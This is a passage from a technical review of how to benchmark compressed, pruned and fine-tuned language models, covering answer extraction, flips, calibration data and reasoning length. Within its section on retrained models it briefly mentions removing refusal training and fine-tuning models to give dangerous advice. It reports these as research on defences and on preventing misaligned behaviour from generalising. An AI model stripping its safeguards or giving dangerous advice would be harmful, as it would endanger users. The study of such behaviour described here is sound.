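If the template is on for the baseline and off for the modified copy, the delta will include these effects. An undamaged copy of this model would appear to lose four to ten points on GSM8K and gain 4.5 on MMLU. lm-eval's warning about a missing template can lead to this mistake because it depends on the model's name.

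The same template can produce different prompts on different days. The released Llama models' template inserts the current date into the system prompt. When Geng and colleagues reran GSM8K on a later date, these models' scores moved by 1.3 to 1.7 points. The scores of the models they had fine-tuned themselves, for which they had fixed the date, moved by at most 0.9 points, so part of the larger movement was probably ordinary run-to-run noise. Still, fixing the date is easy, and it matters most when the baseline score is months old.

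### Output limits

A reply that reaches the output limit usually scores as wrong, even if the model would have gone on to answer correctly. Jo and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens on MMLU, and between 2.8% and 6.8% of replies hit that limit before the model had finished reasoning. Even when each model's replies were scored with the best rule for that model, only 25 to 42% of the unfinished ones counted as correct, far below the models' overall accuracy.

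If compression or fine-tuning makes a model reason for longer, more of its replies hit the length limit and its score falls, even though it might have solved the problems with a higher limit. Raising the limit for both models tests this explanation. A higher limit doesn't help a model that is stuck in a loop, and Jo and colleagues found that repetition caused most of the unfinished replies in their tests. Looping is a real defect, so the affected items should stay in the comparison.

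Accuracy can also hide such a defect. Da and colleagues ran FlexiDepth on a random sample of 500 GSM8K prompts, and it got stuck repeating its answer line on 2.2% of them, which the original model never did. A reply that repeats the right answer until it reaches the length limit can still be scored as correct, so the benchmark score may not drop, but the user still pays for the extra text. In one test, both models could write until they stopped, and each ran in its own serving software. FlexiDepth averaged 330 tokens per reply and the original 116. FlexiDepth reached the length limit on 99 of 3,600 requests, compared with three for the original.

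The same token limit can allow one model to write more text than another. Geng and colleagues stopped every GSM8K reply after 256 tokens, but each token of their encoded model stood for about 1.25 ordinary tokens, so that model could write about a quarter more text before the cutoff. The same problem arises whenever a modification changes the tokenizer.

### Faults in the software

In 2023, Hugging Face found that three programs gave the same models different MMLU scores and ranked them differently. One program compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, another compared the probabilities of the full answers, and the third checked which letter the model would write. A baseline score copied from a model's announcement may come from a different program than the modified model's score, so it can't replace a new run of the baseline.

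Software can also alter the input. Many models are meant to receive a special token at the start of the text. Da and colleagues noticed that lm-eval's Hugging Face backend left it out, while their server added it. On one reading question, this token changed FlexiDepth's most probable first word from "Island" to the marker that ends a reply, which would have produced an empty answer. They avoided the problem by converting each prompt to tokens once and sending the same tokens to every program.

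A software fault can also look like damage from the modification, as it probably did when Kübler and colleagues' 4-bit Llama-3.3-70B dropped 39 points. Running the original and modified models in two programs can separate the two explanations. Da and colleagues did this with FlexiDepth, which skips layers. On BBH, it scored 8.39 points below the original in PyTorch, a standard library for running models, and about 7.9 points below it in the serving software. Because the two losses were similar, skipping layers explains almost all of the drop. If the loss had been large in one program and small in the other, as it was for the 4-bit Llama, the program would have been the more likely cause.

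### Checks that expose these faults

The simplest check is to read replies that were scored as wrong. In Singh's strict-match run, 336 of the 768 failures contained a correct answer, so a random sample of ten would almost certainly have included one. Rarer faults take more reading. About one in twelve of FlexiDepth's failures under flexible-extract was a correct answer that the filter extracted incorrectly, so a reader would need to read about 35 failures for a 95% chance of finding one. It is quicker to start with the items whose scores flipped, because only those affect the delta.

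It also helps to count each model's replies that have no extracted answer and those that reached the output limit. A gap like the one between 20.5% and 9.2% in Da and colleagues' table is a clear sign that the strict delta includes a change of format. This count doesn't catch the errors of flexible-extract, which finds some number in almost any reply.

Scoring the saved replies under two filters takes no extra computing, and lm-eval already does it for GSM8K. If the two deltas differ by more than the equivalence margin, the researcher should read the replies on which the filters disagree. The researcher should also choose the main filter before the run. Otherwise, someone with FlexiDepth's results could pick the filter that turns a loss into a gain of 5.31 points.

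Both models can still fail in the same way under every filter, so the scores themselves matter as well as the difference between them. A baseline score near zero, like that of Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, is a sign of a parsing fault. To find faults that leave the baseline looking normal, the researcher can rerun a few hundred items for both models in a second program. A sample of that size is enough to reveal an error as large as the 39-point drop, but not one of a point or two.

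## Controlled experiments on compressed models

Compression allows the clearest before-and-after comparison because the goal is to keep the model's answers the same. Any loss counts against the method, and a small gain is probably noise. The experimenter also controls what differs between the two runs, which makes it easier to attribute a drop to the compression rather than to a new prompt or filter.

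Quantization can round only a model's weights or also its activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text. Rounding the weights saves memory. Rounding the activations as well lets the chip do arithmetic in the smaller format, which helps most when a server handles many requests at once.

### Three formats at three sizes

Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, compressed the Llama-3.1-Instruct models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. They made three copies of each: one with weights and activations in 8-bit floating point, one with both in 8-bit integers, and one with 4-bit integer weights and 16-bit activations. They ran benchmarks from both versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The newer set is the fairer test because they tuned the compression settings on the older one. The table gives each copy's average score as a share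 of the uncompressed model's.

| Format | 8B, older set | 8B, newer set | 70B, older set | 70B, newer set | 405B, older set | 405B, newer set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 99.3% | 101.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 100.1% | 99.9% |
| 8-bit integer | 100.3% | 101.5% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 98.7% | 96.1% | 99.5% | 97.4% | 100.0% | 98.9% |

The 4-bit copy of the largest model averaged 86.78 on the older benchmark set, almost the same as the original's 86.79. The worst result in the table is for the 4-bit copy of the smallest model on the newer set, where the average fell from 27.6 to 26.5.

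Kurtić and colleagues call 8-bit floating point "effectively lossless". Kübler and colleagues object that this conclusion rests on differences between averages, with no estimate of their uncertainty. The average also gives each benchmark the same weight, so one GPQA question counts about ten times as much as one MMLU-Pro question.

### Baselines close to guessing

The share of a score that a model keeps is easy to misread when the baseline is close to guessing. On a test with four options, guessing scores 25%, so only the part above 25 reflects what the model knows:

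share of score kept = modified score / baseline score

share of margin kept = (modified score − 25) / (baseline score − 25)

| Baseline | Modified | Share of score kept | Share of margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 67.5% | 96% | 94% |
| 30% | 27.5% | 92% | 50% |

Both models lost 2.5 points. The weaker model kept 92% of its score but lost half of its advantage over guessing, which is a floor effect. For the stronger model, the two measures nearly agree. A report that a compressed model "recovers 92%" of a 30% baseline could therefore describe serious damage.

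The newer leaderboard deals with this by subtracting the guessing score and rescaling the rest to 0–100, which causes the opposite problem. After this adjustment, the 8-billion-weight baseline scores 3.7 on GPQA, or about 27.8% of questions right, and the 8-bit floating-point copy scores 5.7, or about 29.3% right. The copy therefore keeps 156% of the baseline's GPQA score in Kurtić and colleagues' figures. If they ran the same 1,192 questions as Kübler and colleagues, the gain is about 18 questions. This GPQA gain is large enough to account for the copy's whole apparent improvement on the newer set.

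On MuSR, the 4-bit copy of the same model kept 83% of its baseline score of 7.6. No other copy kept a smaller share of its baseline on any leaderboard benchmark, but the loss probably amounts to fewer than ten of MuSR's 756 questions.

Kurtić and colleagues recognize that these two ratios are unreliable. When they look for the worst result on any single newer benchmark, they consider only benchmarks with a rescaled baseline above 40, and find that every copy kept at least 97.8% of its baseline. The cutoff removes the noisy cases, but it also removes a real loss. On MMLU-Pro, the smallest model scored 30.8 before 4-bit compression and 28.8 after it, so it kept 93.6%. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so this baseline is far above guessing. Kübler and colleagues later tested a 4-bit copy of the same model from Red Hat, where most of Kurtić's team worked. The copy missed 712 MMLU-Pro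 questions that the original got right, and got 532 right that the original missed. The difference of 180 is about five standard deviations from zero in McNemar's test.

Reporting the difference in points, along with the number of answers that flipped in each direction, avoids both problems because it doesn't involve dividing by a small baseline. It still can't show much loss on a benchmark where the baseline model scores near chance, because the score has little room to fall.

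### The discovery of flips

Before 2024, most papers on compression compared only total scores. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared individual answers in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, and they believe they were the first to describe flips caused by compression. They tested Llama 2 and Yi chat models with 6 to 70 billion weights, mostly in lm-eval. Across six quantization schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about two points of the 16-bit model, but up to 13.6% of items flipped. Only one scheme, which stored the weights in 8 bits and did not quantize the activations, caused almost no flips.

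The count includes only answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise it by 19% on HellaSwag and 43% on MMLU.

The near-balance of losses and gains is surprising. On a four-option question, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer makes it right. Random damage should therefore make a model lose far more right answers than it gains.

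Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the top margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two options. For the unmodified Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the top margin averaged 0.76 when the model answered correctly and 0.43 when it answered incorrectly. Smaller margins are easier to reverse, so wrong answers change more often. In a 4-bit copy of this model, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong answers changed.

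Suppose that a model with these rates gets 600 of 1,000 questions right:

| | If wrong answers changed as rarely as right ones | At the measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that change, all becoming wrong | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong answers that change | 20 | 53 |
| Of those, answers that become right (one in three) | 7 | 18 |
| Net loss | 23 | 12 |

Wrong answers change more often than right ones, which halves the loss. Dutta and colleagues add that more than a third of the changed wrong answers become right, because the remaining options are not equally likely. A model that narrowly preferred a wrong option often had the right one in second place. If half of the 53 changed wrong answers became right, the net loss would be three or four questions in 1,000, although more than 50 answers had flipped.

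The same explanation predicts fewer flips on easy tests, where the model usually assigns a high probability to its answer. One 4-bit format flipped 8 to 16% of answers on MMLU but only 3 to 6% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. On GSM8K, where an early change can alter the rest of the working, 8-bit and 4-bit copies of the larger models flipped 12 to 30% of answers.

Pruning gave similar results. As Dutta and colleagues removed more of the final layers of Llama-2-13B, its MMLU score barely changed at first, while the number of flips grew almost linearly. The same pattern appeared when they deleted individual weights. Someone looking only at the score would have concluded that the early deletions had no effect.

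In one set of results, the number of bits alone was a poor guide to how much compression changed a model's answers. An 8-bit copy of Yi-34B made with SmoothQuant changed 36% of the MMLU answers that the original got right, while a 4-bit copy made with another method changed 3.4%. But the SmoothQuant copies ran in different software from all the others, which may have caused part of the damage.

### Whether flips show harm

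Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model is supposed to imitate the original, so it should be measured by its distance from the original rather than by its ability. They propose reporting flips together with KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. On MMLU, the two measures gave almost identical rankings of compressed models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Flips take less computation and are easier to explain to a user.

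Kübler and colleagues dispute that flips reveal degradation. The table gives their results for compressed models on the six newer leaderboard benchmarks. It leaves out the 8-bit attention cache and the 4-bit Llama-3.3-70B, whose very large drop probably came from a serving bug. The last column gives the smallest p-value from their three combined tests for a loss.

| Model | Compression | Change in score | Flip rate | Smallest p-value |
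|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4-bit weights | −1.73 | 12.63% | below 0.0001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8-bit floating point | +0.04 | 8.71% | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8-bit floating point, dynamic | −0.05 | 7.58% | 0.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8-bit integer | −0.02 | 7.46% | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8-bit weights only | −0.11 | 4.45% | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 8-bit floating point, dynamic | −0.20 | 3.21% | 0.061 |
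| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 8-bit integer | −0.61 | 4.18% | below 0.0001 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 8-bit floating point, dynamic | −0.09 | 6.83% | 0.31 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 4-bit weights | −0.87 | 10.64% | below 0.0001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | Half the weights deleted, then retrained | −2.59 | 20.99% | below 0.0001 |

("Dynamic" means that the software chooses the scale for rounding the activations afresh for each token.)

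The 8-bit floating-point copy of the small Llama flipped 2,201 items, with 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains. It fails a rule that treats a flip rate of 5% or more as damage. However, the 90% interval for its score change runs from −0.26 to +0.35 points, so it would pass an equivalence test on the pooled benchmarks with a margin of half a point, which is a stronger result than "no significant loss".

In the opposite case, the 8-bit integer copy of the 70B model has a flip rate of 4.18%, which would pass the 5% rule, although its loss of 0.61 points is almost certainly real. Flip rates depend on the model and the benchmark as well as the damage, and even unmodified models flip some items from run to run.

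Kübler and colleagues' own method also produces a result that is hard to interpret. The copy with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations has the fewest flips of the five small Llama copies, yet its loss is significant on two of the three tests. Most of the evidence comes from GPQA, where the copy lost 17 questions and gained four, and where the baseline scores only 3.6 points above guessing. With ten copies in the table and three tests for each, a false alarm is quite likely, and the pooled p-value for this copy is not significant, at 0.21.

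The pruned model's MATH score fell from 19.0% to 12.7%, while its MuSR score rose from 38.5% to 46.6%, a gain of 61 correct answers. A single pooled score would obscure these opposite changes. Pruning alone is unlikely to raise the MuSR score that much, but the developers also retrained the model afterward, which may explain the gain.

The two groups disagree less than their papers suggest. Dutta and colleagues say that flips are only a warning that behavior has changed, and that the change may or may not show up in use. Their explanation of flips also supports the other group's view. It implies that many flips happen on questions where the original model had almost no preference between two options, so losing one lucky guess and gaining another leaves a user no worse off on average.

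Kübler and colleagues are therefore right that a flip rate by itself can't show that a model got worse, and a threshold such as 5% has no basis. However, their test doesn't measure whether two models give the same answers. A company that checked the original on 1,000 of its own cases, and then switched to a copy with a flip rate of 8.71%, could expect about 87 results to change if its cases resembled the benchmark. Some would be improvements, but the company wouldn't know which. Dutta and colleagues also found that models with more flips tended to write worse free-form answers, but that claim needs separate evidence. The delta and its interval are enough to support a claim of unchanged accuracy, but a claim that one model can replace another should also be accompanied by the flip rate and the flip rate of a null run.

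### The same method with different sample text

Many quantization methods need sample text, called calibration data, to determine how to round a model's weights. GPTQ rounds the weights layer by layer and adjusts them to make up for the errors it measures on the sample. AWQ uses the sample to find the weights that matter most to the model's activations, then rescales those weights to reduce their rounding error. Both are standard methods for making 4-bit copies, and papers often present one as better than the other.

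Singh tested whether that ranking depends on the sample. For each of four models, he drew five sets of 128 passages from C4, a large collection of web text, and used each set to make one GPTQ copy and one AWQ copy. Both methods used the same passages in the same order. He scored all the copies on MMLU and on 1,000 GSM8K problems, which gives eight combinations of model and benchmark. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest scores of the five copies, in percentage points.

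| Model | Benchmark | Gap between the methods' averages | Range, GPTQ | Range, AWQ | Did the better method change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 1.2 | 4.1 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 9.7 | 1.4 | 3.3 | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 3.1 | 6.4 | 2.9 | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 1.8 | 1.1 | 3.4 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 4.8 | 3.5 | Yes |
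| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 1.7 | 4.0 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 | Yes |

In five of the eight combinations, GPTQ scored higher with some samples and AWQ with others, so a researcher who made one copy with each method could have found either method better.

Reversals alone are weak evidence of a calibration effect. If two methods were equally good and each comparison were a coin toss, 15 of every 16 series of five comparisons would, on average, contain at least one reversal. The ranges are more informative because on MMLU they are 5.5 to 17.5 times the standard error of the paired comparison, far too large for the choice of questions to explain. The five GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B used the same method, settings and source of text, yet they differ by up to 6.4 points, which is more than the loss most papers report for 4-bit compression.

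The GSM8K results are less certain. The ranges there span only about two to three and a half standard errors, and in three of the four models the gap between the methods is too small to resolve with 1,000 problems. The exception is the smallest Qwen model, for which one method led by almost ten points whichever sample Singh used. Three of the five reversals come from GSM8K.

Averaging made the rankings more stable. When Singh repeatedly resampled the questions and the five copies, the ranking of the two averages reversed in fewer than 5% of the trials for six of the eight combinations. He warns that this doesn't show that five copies are enough in general.

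Singh cites two earlier studies that disagree about calibration data. One found that the choice of text matters a great deal, and the other found that newer models are hardly affected by it. Singh responds that neither study measured the gap between two methods. An effect of one or two points can be small relative to a model's total score but larger than the difference between the methods.

This helps explain why careful papers give opposite advice. Kurtić and colleagues found GPTQ and AWQ nearly equal on the leaderboard benchmarks, but GPTQ 2.9 points ahead on chat and programming tests for the 8-billion-weight model. They credit better calibration text and a better rule for clipping extreme weights. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, found the two methods about level on reasoning tests and recommend AWQ, partly because it depends less on the calibration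 text. Singh's MMLU results are consistent with that last point, since GPTQ has the larger range for all four models, but his GSM8K results are mixed.

Other settings can matter even more. An earlier study had reported that an 8-bit integer copy of the 405-billion-weight Llama scored ten points lower on the newer leaderboard set than an 8-bit floating-point copy. Kurtić and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.7 points by tuning the compression.

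One compressed checkpoint (a saved set of weights) therefore isn't enough to evaluate its compression method. A delta describes only the file tested, which is all a user needs when deciding whether to run that file. A claim about GPTQ or 4-bit quantization in general requires several copies made from different samples of calibration text. Methods that simply round each weight to the nearest available value, as in Kurtić and colleagues' 8-bit floating-point copies, use no calibration text and don't have this source of variation.

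### Hard reasoning problems

Results on familiar benchmarks can understate the damage to long chains of reasoning. Liu and colleagues compressed reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights and tested them on three mathematics benchmarks of increasing difficulty. When they stored the weights, activations and attention cache of a 32-billion-weight model in 4 bits, the model lost nothing on GSM8K, 1.40 points on MATH-500, and 4.17 points on AIME-120, a set of 120 competition problems.

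The last figure represents only five problems, and the model sampled its answers, so it is weak evidence on its own. The same order appeared within MATH-500, which labels its problems by difficulty. Part of the reason may be that the GSM8K baseline was already about 94%, and most of the problems were too easy for slight damage to affect the score.

Liu and colleagues found that 8-bit copies scored within a point of the original on average at every size. When only the weights were stored in 4 bits, the smallest model lost 1.36 points and a 32-billion-parameter model lost 0.82. At 3 bits, the smallest model lost more than ten points and the larger one about three. How a model learned to reason may also matter. With 3-bit weights, QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, lost about 15 points on AIME-120, while a model of the same size trained to copy a stronger model's reasoning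 lost about ten. This comparison covers only two models, which also differ in other ways.

Kurtić and colleagues found similar results for 4-bit weights, with less noise because they averaged scores over 20 answers to each problem. A 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model fell from 30.1% to 24.6% on AIME 2024 and from 84.7% to 82.5% on MATH-500. A 32-billion-weight model lost one point on AIME and almost nothing on MATH-500.

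*Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning tests (AIME 2025, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond, BBH and two programming benchmarks) with general tests (HellaSwag, PIQA and MMLU-Pro). The table covers two Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning, and includes the change in the length of that reasoning.

| Model | Copy | Reasoning tests | General tests | Reasoning length |
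|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.9 | −3.0 | +12% |
| Qwen3-4B | AWQ, 4-bit | +0.7 | −0.3 | +8% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPTQ, 3-bit | −5.4 | −2.7 | +49% |
| Qwen3-4B | AWQ, 3-bit | −26.8 | −3.3 | +276% |
| Qwen3-30B | GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.2 | 0.0 | +4% |
| Qwen3-30B | AWQ, 4-bit | −0.7 | −1.3 | +14% |
| Qwen3-30B | GPTQ, 3-bit | −0.1 | −1.7 | +19% |
| Qwen3-30B | AWQ, 3-bit | −6.4 | −4.3 | +33% |

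Each benchmark had only 100 questions, or 30 for AIME, so differences of two or three points in this table mean little. The 3-bit AWQ copy of the small model solved six AIME problems, compared with 23 for the original, and its score on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, fell from 92 to 41. Both drops are far larger than the noise. Yet its score fell only from 94 to 89 on GSM8K and from 50 to 48 on HellaSwag. Someone who ran only those two familiar benchmarks would have seen a slightly weaker model and missed that it had lost most of its ability to solve hard problems.

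Lian and colleagues also tested Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, but those results are hard to use. They acknowledge that it scored zero on one programming benchmark because of a format mismatch. Its GSM8K baseline was only 44%, and one 3-bit copy scored 53%. The model solved 73% of AIME, so such a low baseline on grade-school problems suggests that the scoring missed many correct answers on GSM8K too.

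### Longer reasoning after compression

The last column of that table shows that compression can lengthen a model's reasoning even when accuracy barely changes. The 3-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen3-30B lost only 0.1 points on the reasoning tests but generated 19% more reasoning. When Lian and colleagues ran BBH on Qwen3-4B, the original took 285 seconds and a 4-bit copy took 292, even though the 4-bit format generates tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

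Liu and colleagues had concluded in 2025 that quantized models do not write longer answers, but this finding applied to mild compression, such as 8-bit copies and 4-bit weights. With 3-bit weights, or with everything in 4 bits, they too saw longer output, especially from small models. The two groups still disagree about 4-bit weights, for which Lian and colleagues usually measured an increase of 4 to 14%. Increases that small are hard to see in a chart of average lengths, and 100 questions per benchmark are too few to measure them precisely.

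Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, examined what the extra text contains. They compressed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights, and tested it on MATH-500.

| Copy | Accuracy | Average reasoning length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 85.6% | 5,200 |
| GPTQ, 3-bit weights | 71.6% | 6,800 |
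| Weights, activations and cache in 4 bits | 66.4% | 8,000 |
| AWQ, 3-bit weights | 47.0% | 23,400 |

They then used GPT-5 to sort the wrong answers by cause, after adjusting its instructions until it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. The original model made 72 errors. In 19 of them, it had reached the right solution during its reasoning and then abandoned it. The 3-bit AWQ copy made 265 errors, and 139 of them, about half, were of this kind.

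To find where the two models differ, Lotfi and colleagues gave both the same text and compared their probabilities for the next token. The models agreed closely on mathematical symbols. They differed most on words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which tend to appear where the original model was already uncertain about the next token. This resembles Dutta and colleagues' explanation of flips, in which a small disturbance has the most effect when the model gives its top options similar probabilities. With these models, though, one changed word can lead to thousands of tokens spent rechecking earlier reasoning.

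An intervention by Lotfi and colleagues supports this account. They lowered the probability of 50 such words at every step, without retraining the model. Across five models and several kinds of compression, reasoning became 12 to 23% shorter on average, and accuracy mostly stayed the same or improved. For the 3-bit AWQ copy, the number of abandoned right answers fell by up to 58%. Lowering the probability of 50 random words had no consistent effect.

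A fall in a reasoning score can therefore reflect both lost knowledge and a failure to stop generating, and a tight output limit makes the failure to stop lower the score further. Log-likelihood benchmarks such as MMLU can't detect this failure. For generative benchmarks, evaluators can look for it by comparing the average lengths of the saved replies, which takes no further runs.

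## Controlled experiments on retrained and edited models

Fine-tuning, safety training and unlearning aim to change what a model does, so a modified model that matched its baseline on everything would be a failure. Researchers measure the intended change with a separate test, then run a few standard benchmarks to check that the model kept its other abilities. People who remove a model's refusal training use the same check to show that its other abilities are intact. Score changes are harder to interpret here than after compression, because training can change how a model phrases its answers, which questions it declines and which kinds of test it has practiced, as well as what it knows.

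### Four checks on general ability

An early example is *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), which tested a defense against harmful fine-tuning of open-weight models. The researchers trained Llama-2-7b-chat so that harmful text produced nearly random internal activations, which makes harmful skills harder to relearn. After the strongest attack in their main experiment, a classifier gave the ordinary model's answers an average harmfulness score of 0.73, compared with 0.12 for the defended model. They acknowledge that stronger attacks succeed. To check that the defense preserved harmless behavior, they ran standard lm-eval benchmarks before and after applying it, along with tests of ethical judgment and stereotyping.

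| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| MMLU | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| HellaSwag | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Ethics | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| CrowS-Pairs (stereotypes) | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the defense does not degrade capability, but the table supports only the weaker claim that any loss is small. Five of the seven scores fell and one rose. Because the scores are rounded to two decimals, a printed drop of one point could be anything from almost nothing to almost two points. If the ARC-Easy drop really is two points, or about 48 of 2,380 questions, it would be statistically significant as long as fewer than about 25% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. Rosati and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on five harmless text-generation tasks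 and got nearly identical results. This checks whether the model can still learn, which a benchmark run can't measure.

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) changed the values that models express. They had three models rate 594 statements about ten basic human values, such as security and achievement. For each value, they trained a copy of each model to give statements about that value the lowest rating and keep its usual ratings for the others. For most values with enough test cases, the copies' judgments of quarrels described on Reddit also shifted in the expected direction. The table compares each original model with the average of its ten copies.

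| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Delta | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 68.10 | 65.85 | −2.25 | 80.44 | 80.26 | −0.18 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 68.44 | 67.12 | −1.32 | 77.79 | 75.75 | −2.04 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.98 | 71.56 | −1.42 | 88.55 | 87.22 | −1.33 |

Nie and colleagues see no catastrophic damage, and the scores support this. But all six averages fell, and the MMLU losses are probably real. The smallest is 1.32 points, while the standard error on the full benchmark would be under 0.4 points even if a fifth of the answers had flipped between right and wrong. The GSM8K losses could be due to chance. An average over ten copies can also hide a large loss in one of them. For example, the Falcon average on MMLU would be the same if nine copies had lost nothing and the tenth had lost more than 22 points.

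The third study used benchmarks to rule out an alternative explanation of its main result. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to stop bad behavior that a model learns in one context from spreading to others. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA on documents about a special mode, marked by an invented word, in which AI systems may behave badly. Then they fine-tuned the model to give dangerous advice in that mode and tested it outside the mode. On tests unlike the fine-tuning data, it averaged 17% misaligned answers, compared with 41% for a model that was not trained on the documents.

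A model that has lost the ability to write sensibly might also give less harmful advice. O'Brien and colleagues therefore ran every version on eight benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, AIME 2025, GSM8K, IFEval, PIQA, a spelling test called CUTE and a test of factual recall called PopQA. They used Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, instead of lm-eval. All versions scored within a narrow band on most benchmarks, and O'Brien and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic loss of ability is not an obvious explanation for the lower rate. The evidence supports that conclusion, but it would not be enough to show that ability was unchanged, partly because one AIME problem counts as much in their summary score as about 400 MMLU-Pro questions.

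In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 retrained models with the versions they started from. They used 12 benchmarks covering nearly 100 subjects and sorted the subjects into nine groups. They counted answers that changed from right to wrong as losses and answers that changed from wrong to right as gains. They reported the two separately instead of subtracting total scores, because learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another.

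Some of those losses are lucky guesses that failed the second time. To remove them, Harmon and colleagues estimate their share on a test with *k* options, where the two scores are fractions:

lucky losses = (1 − score before) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − score after)

If a model scores 80% both times on a four-option test, the formula gives 1.3% of the questions. This estimate is probably too low, because the formula spreads the second run's errors evenly over all questions. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses. On that assumption, this model knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses the other 26.7%. A quarter of its guesses are right the first time, or 6.7% of all questions. If it guesses again on the questions it first guessed right, it gets three quarters of them wrong, or 5% of all questions. A null run of the unmodified model would measure this share directly.

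The main finding is that forgetting is mostly low to moderate in models that developers have released. Instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to follow requests, lowered performance most on questions about culture and general knowledge and improved it in mathematics. Training base models to reason produced larger gains in mathematics and logic, again with losses in culture and knowledge. Larger models usually forgot less. Merging a retrained model with the model it started from did not reliably restore what it had lost. In two of the three models tested, mixing in even a small share of the old weights lowered performance.

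Other fine-tuned models have lost much more. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning lowered general-capability scores by 33.2 points on average. The worst of its nutrition models, a version of Qwen3-8B, flagged only 10.7% of non-food questions as unrelated to food, down from 99.6%. Selection may explain part of the contrast with Harmon and colleagues, because developers rarely publish a model that is obviously broken. The nutrition result also shows how loosely people use the word "forgetting", since a model can stop pointing out that a question isn't about food without losing any knowledge.

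### Training can teach or unteach the answer format

A benchmark with a strict answer format rewards any training that happens to teach the format. Strozzi (2026), in *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, fine-tuned small Qwen3.5 models on 353 worked solutions to reasoning tasks, each of which ended in a line beginning with "ANSWER:". The test had 200 tasks. For 167 of them, a program looked for that line, and for the other 33, which asked for free-form answers, a grading model read the reply. Strozzi later had the grading model read the replies to all 200 tasks. These are the results for the version with four billion weights, without extra instructions in the prompt:

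| Scoring | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer line required for 167 tasks | 0.0% | 83.5% | +83.5 |
| Grading model reads every reply | 85.0% | 92.0% | +7.0 |

Strozzi read some of the original model's replies and found step-by-step reasoning that led to the correct answer, but often without the required final line. The strict score would have made a seven-point gain look as if the model had learned to reason from nothing.

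The format can't explain all 200 failures, however. The 33 free-form tasks didn't require the answer line, yet the original model failed all of them in the strict run. It passed 170 tasks in the lenient run, so it must have passed at least three of the 33. Strozzi generated new replies from the original model for the lenient run, so something besides the scoring probably differed between the two runs. An earlier version of the study had compared replies from two different programs and wrongly concluded that the smallest model had learned only the format.

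Format training can also reverse a ranking. With the strict rule and a written procedure in the prompt, a fine-tuned model with two billion weights scored 82.5%, ahead of Anthropic's much stronger Claude Haiku 4.5 at 80.0%. When the grading model graded every reply, Haiku scored 98.5% and the fine-tuned model 91.5%. The strict rule lowered Haiku's score the most because Haiku had not been trained on the required format.

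Training can also make a model stop answering in the expected format. Harmon and colleagues found high forgetting in OpenCodeReasoner, a family of models trained on programming problems, and then read the replies. When the options were numbers, the models often answered with the number instead of its letter. Related models from NVIDIA put their answers inside Python code. Another model, given a plain chat prompt, answered a question about a US president and then carried on writing code. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that the losses and gains they measured for these models depend heavily on the extraction method. A researcher who saw only the score changes would conclude that learning to program had damaged the models' general knowledge.

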